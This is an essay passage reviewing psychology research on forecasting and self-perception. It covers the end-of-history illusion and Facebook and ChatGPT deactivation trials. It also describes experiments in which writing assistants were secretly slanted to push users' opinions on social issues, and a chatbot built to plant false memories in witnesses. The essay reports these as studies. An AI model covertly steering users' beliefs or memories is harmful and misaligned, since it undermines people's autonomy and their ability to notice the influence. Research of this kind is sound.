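*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) examined how well people foresee changes in themselves over ten years, a much longer period than the days or weeks involved with snacks and phone apps. More than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 answered surveys about their personalities, values and preferences. Some predicted how much they would change in the next decade, and others reported how much they had changed in the last one. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported, so 30-year-olds, for example, predicted less change than 40-year-olds reported. The name comes from the idea that people treat the present as the point at which they have finished changing.

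Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves instead of measuring how much they had changed. The 30-year-olds might have predicted correctly, while the 40-year-olds exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection and compared their results with a separate survey that had measured 3,808 people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the survey's two measurements was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In the original study, the agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but to predict too little.

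That comparison doesn't establish a bias towards the present, because a sensible forecast can also understate change. Imagine two people who both rate their satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10. Neither can tell whether it will rise or fall, so each gives 7 as a best guess for ten years' time. One ends up at 9 and the other at 5, so each has changed by two points after predicting no change. Their errors would come from a lack of information about the future rather than from a bias towards the present.

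The questions about preferences have the same weakness. The researchers asked people whether they would have the same best friend and the same favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday in ten years. Someone who sees a 40% chance of having a new best friend should answer "the same". If everyone saw a 40% chance and was right, nobody would predict a new best friend, but 40% would have one.

Quoidbach and colleagues have a partial answer. They also asked 1,163 adults how much they would change, or had changed, as a person, without asking in what way. A person who expects to change but doesn't know how could still say "a lot". People again predicted less change than older people reported, although this result relies on memory. In another study, people offered more to see their current favourite band in ten years' time than a comparison group offered to see, in the coming week, the band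 that had been their favourite ten years earlier. The researchers counted the difference as overpaying. Someone who expected to lose interest should have offered less, but the comparison group may also have offered less because their old favourites had declined.

The same problem reappeared in an argument over life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri concluded in 2019, from surveys that followed the same Americans for about two decades, that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the data and concluded that people expected too little change. They argued that average satisfaction can stay constant while individuals' satisfaction rises and falls. Among 3,909 people, the actual changes, whether up or down, were on average 0.15 points larger than the predicted ones.

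Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that the disagreement came from measuring change with or without its direction. The two people in the example who predicted 7 were exactly right on average if rises and falls are allowed to cancel out, even though each was wrong by two points. Quoidbach and colleagues are right that individuals change more than their predictions suggest, but their result does not establish a bias, because it does not show that people could have made better predictions.

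The snack study avoids this difficulty because the employees knew when they would eat and roughly how hungry they would be. Random uncertainty would not make people who are hungry today choose more chocolate for next week than people who have just had lunch. Research on the end of history illusion is therefore weaker support for projection bias than its much larger sample suggests.

### Forecasts about AI

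Evidence about AI mostly concerns first encounters. In 2024, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that people had underestimated how much it would help. Projection bias could explain this, since lonely people may find it hard to imagine feeling less lonely. But people may also not have known how well the chatbot could hold a conversation. Shi and colleagues found that people who would have preferred a human listener were pleasantly surprised by an AI, and either explanation could apply there too.

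People can also expect too much of AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had studied without it greatly overestimated how much it would have raised their test scores. Projection bias can't explain that error, because the students were estimating a test score rather than predicting what they would enjoy.

Becker and colleagues collected forecasts from METR's developers before weeks of AI use, but only about speed. To study projection bias, the researchers would also have had to ask how much the developers expected to dislike working without AI by the end of those weeks, and then ask again at the end. The developers who later refused to do half their work without AI might have been surprised by their reluctance, but nobody had recorded what they expected.

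Forecasts would be particularly useful where enjoyment and wanting diverge, as they did for some participants during the four weeks of conversations in Kirk and colleagues' study. A participant might correctly predict on the first day that the novelty would wear off but fail to predict that she would be sad when the conversations ended.

Researchers could adapt the snack study to measure projection bias directly. They would randomly assign half the participants to a month of writing with AI help and the other half to a month of writing unaided. Everyone would then predict how much they would enjoy unaided writing after a second month, either with or without help. The researchers would randomly assign the second month too, and compare the predictions with what people reported at the end.

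The most informative group would be people who had help in the first month and were about to go without it. They would already have written both with and without the assistant, so they would lack little information. If a month were long enough for tastes to change and recover, then with Ruth's figures they would predict 5.5 and end up at 8. People who had not yet used AI might predict 5.5 for the end of a month with help and end up at 3, but this error would be harder to interpret because they might not know what AI help was like.

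### Consent beforehand, and comparisons made afterwards

Projection bias weakens consent that people give in advance. Suppose Ruth reads on a consent form that many users come to dislike writing unaided. She may believe it, sign, and still expect to lose only half as much enjoyment as she will. People tend to know the direction of such a change already, and the warning does not correct her estimate of its size.

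People sometimes make better forecasts when they think about how they adapt. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people without kidney disease predicted that their quality of life on long-term dialysis would be 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own at 0.56. In later research, healthy people's predictions about illness moved closer to patients' ratings after researchers prompted them to think carefully about adaptation. Ruth might similarly make a better forecast if the form asked her to recall how she felt about reading maps before and after she had satellite navigation, though the phone experiment suggests she might still not act on it.

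Ruth's judgement in July could be right even if her forecast in January was wrong, because by July she has experienced the change and no longer has to predict it. The personality surveys suggest that, on average, people can report past change more accurately than they predict future change. People do misremember their earlier attitudes, but that is a different error and needs its own evidence.

Projection bias can affect her judgement in July if she has to imagine what her life would have been like without the assistant. Suppose her enjoyment of writing is 6 now that she has its help. If she accurately remembers that it was 8 in January, she will conclude that the job has become less enjoyable. If she instead imagines how much she would now enjoy writing if she had never used the assistant, her present dislike of unaided work lowers her estimate from 8 to 5.5, and she concludes that the assistant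 has made the job more enjoyable. A researcher who asks "Do you enjoy this more than you did in January?" could therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Are you better off than you would have been without it?"

Frances faces the same difficulty when she tries to imagine life on the board. In April she wants to be at home, so she may underestimate how much she would have enjoyed late meetings if her values had not changed. Even an accurate estimate would not settle whether her old or new values should count.

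## Changes of opinion that users do not notice

Ruth knows that she writes letters differently from how she did in January, but people can also change an opinion without noticing. If an assistant has changed someone's view of the death penalty and she believes she has always held the new one, asking her whether the AI was good for her won't reveal the change. Researchers have studied this by giving people a writing assistant that favours one side of a debate, then asking what they think of the topic and of the assistant. These experiments test whether people notice an influence, but not whether they would endorse it.

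### An assistant with a view on social media

The first demonstration was *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on an imitation of Reddit with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. For the rest, GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 argue to half of these people that social media is good for society, and to the other half that it is bad. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested took the intended side.

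People with the assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, yet they were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. In a survey of their opinions after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). The effect on the writing was largest among those who wrote fastest, so some people probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, but the effect was still clear among people who took four to six minutes.

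Few people noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those whose own view matched the assistant's disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose view differed. About 34% of the first group and 20% of the second said that the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument.

These answers are weaker evidence of unawareness than they look. The question about balance asked two things at once, and someone could have agreed because each suggestion seemed reasonable. The figures for influence may not be too low, either. A rise from 35% to 45% could come from 10 people in every 100 changing their answer, and more than that reported an influence. Many others probably shifted slightly, but nobody recorded participants' opinions beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether the people who reported an influence were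 the ones whose opinions changed.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the discussion to ask participants what they had thought before it, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. Participants were assigned to assistants at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. But the opinions they remembered differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the treatment, which suggests that some people misremembered their new opinion as their earlier one. This also makes the comparison between 10% and 30% harder to interpret. Someone whom the assistant persuaded, but who remembered having agreed with it all along, would count as a person whose view it had matched from the start.

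### Opinions recorded weeks in advance

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first experiment, published two more in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. People who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't seem to account for the whole shift.

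Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. This group was self-selected, so the comparison is no longer fully random, but the selection probably makes the shift look smaller, because people who reject every pro-testing suggestion are presumably less keen on testing to begin with.

In the second experiment, the researchers addressed the main gap in the 2023 study by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who wrote with it moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group did not move.

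Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. These denials are less plausible than those in 2023. For the average to move by half a point, half the participants would have to move by one point, for example, or a quarter of them by two. The changes would have to be distributed oddly for everyone who denied an influence to be right.

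The researchers had expected warnings to help, but people told about the bias before they wrote, or straight afterwards, did not shift noticeably less. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Press accounts differ on how specific the warnings were. Science News likens them to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, whereas Naaman says that people learned the AI would be, or had been, biased. To undo a shift of half a point, a person has to know that she has shifted, in which direction and roughly how far, and even the more specific warning would leave her to guess much of this.

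Some people who kept their new view after the explanation may have been reasonable to do so. One of the AI's suggestions was that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone persuaded by this might still find it persuasive after learning why the AI had offered it.

Neither experiment shows how long the changes last, because the researchers measured opinions soon after the writing. Nobody knows whether weeks of use would add to the effect or whether it would fade. The researchers also made their assistants one-sided on purpose, so the size of the shifts is weak evidence of how much an ordinary assistant changes people's opinions.

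### Control over the text

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, again including Naaman and Jakesch, studied what writers do while this happens. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant and interviewed them straight afterwards, using a replay of each session to jog their memories. Many said that a suggestion had appeared before they had worked out what they wanted to say. From then on they mostly decided whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than deciding what they thought.

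Participants felt in control because they could reject or rewrite any suggestion. One denied having been influenced, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But being able to reject suggestions did not give participants control over which ones the assistant offered.

Suppose Ruth is drafting an article for the practice's newsletter on feeding dogs raw meat. If a colleague went through the arguments with her, she would accept four points in favour and four against. The assistant suggests only the four against. She considers each one, agrees with it and leaves it in. The article is one-sided, and her opinion may shift against raw meat too. If a researcher asks whether the assistant made her say anything she didn't believe, she can truthfully say no.

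Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, and the results fit this account. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. On average the AI supplied about 31% of the text, but people finished only 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent so long reading its suggestions.

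Rejecting a suggestion did not prevent the assistant from influencing people either. Two of the people interviewed disagreed with their assistant and wrote replies to its points, so those points still determined what they wrote about. This may partly explain why opinions shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, though arguing against the assistant might be expected to push some of them away from its view.

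Some writers did notice. One, whose assistant was much more positive about social media than they were, described it as "skewed in its agenda" and decided not to use such suggestions. Another said that the AI had persuaded them that the drawbacks were greater, and that they had begun to think less about the benefits. A third had planned to write mostly about the benefits but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment. After going over the session, this writer acknowledged the change but was not bothered by it, because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

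The first of these writers noticed because the assistant kept disagreeing with them, which matches the higher rate of detection among people with opposing views in 2023. If people notice a slant because they disagree with it, it should become harder to detect the more it persuades them, since users who have moved towards the assistant's view will find less to object to in its suggestions. The replay may have helped the third writer, but so may half an hour of questions about the suggestions. The interviewers had no earlier record of anyone's opinion to compare with these accounts.

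### Remembering the new opinion as the old one

Decades before anyone wrote with an AI, psychologists had found that people often fail to notice changes in their own opinions. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970) asked students for their opinion on an issue and a week later had them write an essay arguing against that opinion, which changed many of their minds. Some students then gave their current opinion, while others tried to recall their answer from the week before. The recalled answers were closer to the new opinions than to the original ones. Bem believed that people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour. Critics disputed that theory, partly because people's initial opinions did affect how far they moved, but they disagreed about why attitudes change and did not challenge the finding about memory.

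In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman studied a situation closer to an ordinary conversation. According to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, they asked high-school students about several social issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed bussing in small groups of people who shared their view. Each group also included someone working for the researchers, whose role was to argue hard for the other side. Many students moved towards that person's position. When asked to recall their original answers, they gave answers closer to their new opinions. None of them said that the discussion had changed their mind.

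Michael Ross, whose study-skills experiment found the opposite error, proposed in 1989 that both errors come from people's implicit theories of how they change. People expect a course to improve them, but hardly anyone expects their opinion on bussing to change in two weeks, so the students in those discussions assumed they had always held their current opinion. If Ross is right, Ruth could exaggerate how much the assistant has improved her letters, as she might in a retrospective pretest, and in the same interview overlook how much it has changed her opinions.

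Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, ran two newer experiments with students who held firm beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The students recorded their beliefs in a screening survey. Between 6 and 11 weeks later, they read an article of nearly 2,000 words that argued one side. They then reported their current belief, handed in the sheet and tried to recall their original answer. In the table, 1 is the firmest form of a student's original belief, 5 is unsure and 9 is complete conversion to the opposite belief.

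| | Original answer | After reading | Recalled original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, opposing article | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First experiment, agreeing article | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second experiment, opposing article | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second experiment, agreeing article | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing article changed their belief by 1.79 points but remembered a change of only 0.44 (4.02 − 3.58). This gap slightly overstates how much persuasion they missed, because Wolfe and Williams had picked people with extreme answers, and regression to the mean probably accounts for part of the change. Students who read an article they already agreed with also became less certain. Subtracting their changes leaves an effect of the opposing article of 1.37 points on belief and 0.93 on recollection of the earlier belief. The students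 therefore failed to remember about two thirds of the change the article caused. The proportion was similar in the second experiment (0.88 of 1.42).

Students who remembered more of the article were no better at recalling their old belief, so close reading doesn't seem to prevent the error. The students may also have been guessing sensibly from their present beliefs. Someone who can't recall a number she circled two months ago has little else to go on, and since most beliefs don't change in that time, her guess will usually be about right. It will be wrong if something has changed her mind, and researchers most need accurate recall in those cases.

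### Asked what changed their minds

People who know they have changed their minds may still be wrong about why. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their own behaviour and, when asked to explain it, give a reason that sounds plausible.

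People also report influences that didn't happen. In another of the experiments, many people who had watched a film while a power saw ran outside said the noise had lowered their ratings, although it had made no measurable difference. A user who says an assistant changed her mind could be mistaken in the same way.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the test was unfair. The researchers knew about the effect of position because they had compared many choices, while each shopper had made only one. A difference between averages also doesn't prove that any particular shopper's explanation was false, since some might have chosen the same pair wherever it lay. The objection also applies to the writing experiments. Participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments never saw what they would have thought after writing alone, just as METR's developers never saw how long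 the same task would have taken without AI. Their failure to notice is therefore more excusable, though their denials are no more accurate.

### Witness statements written with GPT

An assistant might also change what people remember of an event. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of an apparent robbery, in which a person in a helmet enters a shop and people fall to the floor. After 15 minutes, the participants wrote a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used GPT-4 without added instructions. The other 15 used a version that the researchers had instructed to follow a protocol for interviewing witnesses, so it asked open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoided leading ones, such as whether the vehicle was red.

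An hour later, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a test of what the video had shown, but those who had used ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder more harshly (8.2 compared with 10.0 on a scale from 3 to 21). In the guided group, people who felt they understood the incident clearly also tended to remember it better (a correlation of 0.55). Among users of ordinary GPT-4, those who felt they understood it clearly tended to trust the AI's output more (0.66), but the researchers found no link between this feeling and accurate memory.

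With so few people, these results are only suggestive. The researchers tested four differences, and the one in judgements only just reached statistical significance. Everyone used an AI, so the study can't show whether GPT-4 made anyone's memory or judgement worse than writing without it would have. Zhou and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Chan and colleagues (2024), who included a group without a chatbot. In that experiment, people interviewed by a generative chatbot about a crime they had witnessed reported more false memories, some of which persisted. The chatbot was designed to ask misleading questions, so the experiment shows that an AI interviewer can distort a witness's memory, but not that ordinary ones do.

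If the pattern in the smaller study holds up, it would matter for retrospective judgements, because a researcher who asks Ruth how sure she is of her account of the past six weeks would be relying on how clearly she feels she remembers them to tell accurate memories from inaccurate ones.

### A record from before

A person who doesn't know her view has changed can't judge the change. If Ruth answered "yes" to a general question about the assistant, she wouldn't be approving or disapproving of its effect on her opinions, because she wouldn't have considered that effect. The researcher needs a record of what Ruth thought before she started using the assistant.

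Changes of opinion are easy to record when the judgements are small and repeated. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged 150 times, without AI, whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then continued judging faces, but after each answer they saw a biased AI's response and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of cases when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. The researchers could count every revision without asking anyone to remember it.

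Opinions are harder to measure, since asking for one may fix it in place. The best solution so far is to ask weeks earlier, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues and Wolfe and Williams did. Users can do something similar. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to an AI.

The record shows that an opinion changed, but not why. Suppose Ruth's opposition to raw-meat diets was 4 out of 7 in January and is 6 now. If receptionists who never used the assistant went from 4 to 5 over the same months, perhaps because of a salmonella scare in the news, the assistant's average effect on people like her is about one point. Its effect on Ruth herself could be two points or none.

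The record would not show that the change was bad, either. People often pick up true beliefs without noticing where they came from. The writer who drifted towards harassment and mental health was right that these are real problems, and may have ended up better informed. Users can also approve of false beliefs, as some of Claude's users did, so whether users notice or approve of a change does not show whether the new belief is true.

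There is still a reason to be suspicious of the shifts in these experiments. In the 2023 experiment, people were randomly assigned an assistant that either praised or criticised social media, and opinions moved by about the same amount either way. The two groups can't both have been moving towards the right answer. Each point a person accepted may have been sound, but their overall view depended partly on a random assignment they didn't know about, and many people would object to that even if they accepted every point.

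To find out whether Ruth would, a researcher could show her the answer she gave in January and the arguments that an assistant with the opposite slant would have suggested. She might go back to 4. She might stay at 6 and explain that the practice has since treated two dogs for salmonella, which the researcher could check. Or she might insist that the 4 was a mistake and that she has always thought raw meat was a bad idea. The studies of memory suggest that this last reply would be common, and the researcher should give it less weight than her January answer.

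## Two weeks without AI assistants

Ruth's January answers would show a researcher what she used to think, but not what her life would be like now without the assistant. Ruth could learn some of this by not using the assistant for two weeks. She would write her own letters, and when she didn't know what to say to her brother, she might phone her friend. Afterwards she could compare two ways of living she had experienced within the same month, instead of comparing one with an old memory or a guess.

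A break would still only show her what happens when she stops using the assistant, which can differ from how things would have gone if she had never started. If her friend has given up expecting calls, the two weeks may be lonelier than usual, even though she stopped calling because of the assistant. Her letters may take longer to write than they did in January because she is out of practice.

### Mill's competent judge

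In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both, whom he called the only competent judges. If all or almost all of them clearly preferred one, and not from a sense of moral duty, that pleasure was the more desirable. Mill was comparing intellectual pleasures with sensory ones, but a researcher can use the same idea to compare life with and without an AI assistant. By this standard, Ruth is not yet competent to judge, because she has experienced only one of the two in her current circumstances.

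Mill accepted that people who know both higher and lower pleasures often choose the lower. He thought some do so out of weakness, like those who ruin their health through indulgence though they know health is the greater good. Ruth's habit of opening the assistant every evening would therefore not count as her verdict. Mill also considered people who are enthusiastic about noble things when young but later grow lazy and selfish. He thought they lose the capacity for higher pleasures before they settle for lower ones, so they are no longer fit to compare the two.

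This reply shows a weakness in the test. If living in one condition can change how well a person appreciates the other, someone has to decide which people have lost that ability. Researchers who dismissed everyone who preferred the assistant, on the grounds that it had dulled their taste for company, would be assuming their conclusion. A break from the assistant can also change a user's judgement. On the second day Ruth may miss it mainly because her routines depend on it, and by the fourteenth she may have forgotten how useful it was. But unlike a new parent in one of Paul's cases, she can go back and judge again.

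### Blocking ChatGPT for fourteen days or one

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, arranged such a break for 625 American ChatGPT users. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many earlier trials had looked at what happens when people start using AI, whereas her team wanted to study the effects of sustained use. All participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so most of this use was closer to Ruth's letters than to her questions about her brother.

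The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 people, the control group, to go without them for one day. Because both groups took a break, it was harder for participants to guess what answers the researchers hoped for. A browser extension blocked 36 assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. It could not detect the use of other companies' assistants on phones, so the researchers relied on participants to report this. Among those who completed the final survey of the break, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the control group had kept to the break fully.

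| Measure | Two-week group minus one-day group (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| **During the break** | |
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| In-person contact | 0.18 |
| Social support | 0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 (could be chance) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| **Two weeks after the break** | |
| Loneliness | −0.16 |
| Sense of competence | 0.18 |
| Sense of autonomy | 0.18 |
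| Reported time using AI | −0.43 |

The effect on loneliness is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group was less lonely than about 54% of the control group. The published figures imply an interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect differences of 0.30 or more. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates tend to be exaggerated, so the true effect may be even smaller.

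More in-person contact may explain the fall in loneliness. In short daily surveys, people in the two-week group reported more social interactions than the control group. The difference widened as the break went on, so most of it would not have appeared in a break of a day or two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas, that people don't think of as social but that keep them in touch. They found no sign that the extra contact had cut into working hours, although someone without an assistant may get less done in the same hours.

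Loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, as we would expect if they had gradually built their routines around it. But people who used AI for more of the day did not benefit more than lighter users. This is surprising if AI was displacing contact, because the block removed more AI use for the heavier users.

The break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. The increases in competence and autonomy became significant only two weeks after the break ended, when people were free to use AI again. On these scales, autonomy means feeling that one's actions are one's own choice, which is much less than Christman's test requires. Perhaps people learned that they could manage without an assistant and kept that confidence when they went back. They may also have been proud of completing the break. The autonomy result was borderline significant once the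 researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, so it may not reappear in another trial.

### What people wrote about the break

At the end, people in the two-week group described in their own words how their social interactions had changed. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers by theme. People described better social interaction in 41.5% of answers, little or no change in 42.3%, and worse or mixed interaction in 8.8%. They described seeking out more contact in 18.8% of answers, and in 7.7% they mentioned turning to others for something they would otherwise have got from AI.

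The measurements are compatible with an even split between people who described an improvement and people who described no change. In-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations on average relative to the control group. If all of that rise had come from the 41.5% who described an improvement, their average rise would have been about 0.44, which a person could plausibly notice. But the rise could equally have come from people who noticed nothing. The paper reports the written accounts and the scores separately, so it doesn't show whether the people who described better social lives had more in-person contact than before.

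Comparing each person's account with their daily surveys would test how well people detect an influence on their social lives. The test would be fairer than the one METR's developers faced, because these participants had recently lived under both conditions. The control group would need to answer the same question, because some people see more of their friends in any given fortnight. Without the control group's answers, we can't tell how many of the 41.5% would have reported an improvement anyway.

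Even if participants' accounts were accurate, they would not show whether participants endorsed AI's influence on their lives, because the researchers did not ask. A man might notice that he had started phoning his sister for recipes again, enjoy the calls, and still prefer to get a recipe from an assistant in ten seconds. Another might notice no change in his social life but regret that he could no longer draft a difficult email alone.

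### Reported use and logged use

Two weeks after the break, people in the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the control group did, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, and using it less intensively. Zhao and colleagues could check this against ChatGPT records for 326 of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey. Those in the two-week group spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT than in the fortnight before the study, or about 5 fewer a day. But the groups did not differ significantly in recorded time, messages or chat sessions.

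One explanation is that people misjudged their own use. Someone who has just gone two weeks without AI has good reason to think of herself as someone who uses it less, and she may infer her current habits from that belief. The students in Conway and Ross's study similarly inferred that a course had improved their study skills. She may also want to please the researchers who paid her to abstain.

The reports could still be right. People reported their use of AI in general, while the records covered only ChatGPT, so a person who cut down on other assistants would have reported a fall that did not appear in the records. About a quarter of those who answered the follow-up did not share their records. The estimate for logged time is also too imprecise to rule out a large fall or a large rise. The estimate for the number of chat sessions appears more precise and is close to zero, which is some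 evidence against a large fall in ChatGPT use.

The disagreement also matters for the main result, because all the trial's social outcomes were self-reported. A person who overstates how much she has cut down on AI might also overstate how many people she has seen. And if her use had returned to normal, lower use couldn't explain why she still reported feeling less lonely. She might have kept up some of the contacts she revived during the break, or she might have come to see herself as more sociable and answered the loneliness questions accordingly.

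### Drop-out and the $40 condition

People left the control group much more often than the two-week group. The final survey of the break reached 85.9% of the people assigned to two weeks but only 74.3% of the control group. Pay may explain the difference, since participants earned $80 for completing the two-week break and $5.71 for completing the control group's single day.

Unequal drop-out can create a difference between groups that were identical at the start. If the people who left the control group were mostly those whose social lives were going well, those who stayed would be lonelier than the full group. As a rough calculation, suppose 86 of every 100 control participants had finished, as in the other group, instead of 74. The extra 12 would have been 14% of the finishers. To erase a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 standard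 deviations more than the other finishers' did. That seems too much for drop-out to explain the whole effect, though it could explain part of it. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for drop-out, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had recorded.

The sample also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, much as METR lost developers from its second trial. Users who depend on an assistant for their income would have had good reason to refuse, as would those who feel unable to get through an evening without one. A break would be most informative for these users, who have the most to lose by stopping and perhaps the most to learn. We can't tell from the trial whether they would become less lonely or merely less productive.

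### What people demanded after a month without Facebook

Zhao and colleagues took much of their design from research on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. Their well-being improved and their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news. Someone deciding whether to endorse Facebook's influence would have to weigh these effects against one another rather than rely on a single score.

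Allcott and colleagues also measured how much money people would demand to give up Facebook, a method that the ChatGPT trial used only as an entry condition. After four weeks without Facebook, people demanded less, and they kept using it less after the experiment ended. The researchers concluded that the usual measures may overstate how much people benefit from the service.

Suppose a user would want $100 to give up Facebook for a month. After a month without it, she would want only $85 to give it up for another. She may have learned something. If she had expected to feel cut off but found that her friends texted her instead, $85 is the better-informed price, and Mill would be right to prefer it. But the month may instead have weakened a habit. In that case she was right both times about how much she would mind giving up Facebook, and she now minds it less. The fall in price alone doesn't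 distinguish between these explanations, and neither does the fall in use.

Restoring her access and asking again two months later would help show why her price fell. If her habit had weakened, the price should rise back towards $100 as she returned to Facebook. If she had learned that she could do without Facebook, the price should mostly stay down, unless she forgot what the month was like. The same check would suit Ruth. Projection bias may lead her to expect too little enjoyment from unaided writing, and a break long enough for her enjoyment to recover would correct that forecast.

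### Smaller effects in a larger sample

Much larger experiments before the 2020 presidential election found modest effects on mood. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, compared people who deactivated an account for six weeks with people who deactivated it for one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. In the working paper of the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compare the average change to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes in the study.

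The ChatGPT trial may have found no effect on mood because it was too small. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs nearly 9,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. The trial had 625, compared with 19,857 in the Facebook experiment and 15,585 in the Instagram experiment. The ChatGPT trial's estimated difference in mood at the follow-up was 0.076, which is slightly larger than the Facebook effect but far too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Giving up AI might therefore affect mood as much as giving up Facebook does.

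The newer experiments also show why researchers should record what people do with the time they gain. About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. Deactivating Facebook cut their use of it by 37 minutes a day, but they spent most of that time on other apps, so their total app use fell by only 9 minutes. Those who deactivated Instagram moved all of the time to other apps. The 2020 paper, which relied on people's own reports, found a larger shift to life offline. People may have overstated that shift, but the newer experiments also took place in autumn 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home.

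Nobody has comparable records for the ChatGPT trial. Its participants reported spending more time with other people, and they may have been right, since people who lose access to a writing tool wouldn't obviously turn to TikTok. But some presumably typed their questions into a search engine instead. Phone records, or messages and calls logged with consent, would show how many turned to a person.

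### A better break from AI

A trial designed to test users' judgements should block the assistant rather than ask people to cut down. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 participants in total, in which researchers told some young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The instruction didn't improve their mental health, but the vast majority of them exceeded their limits, which makes the result much weaker evidence about what using social media less would do.

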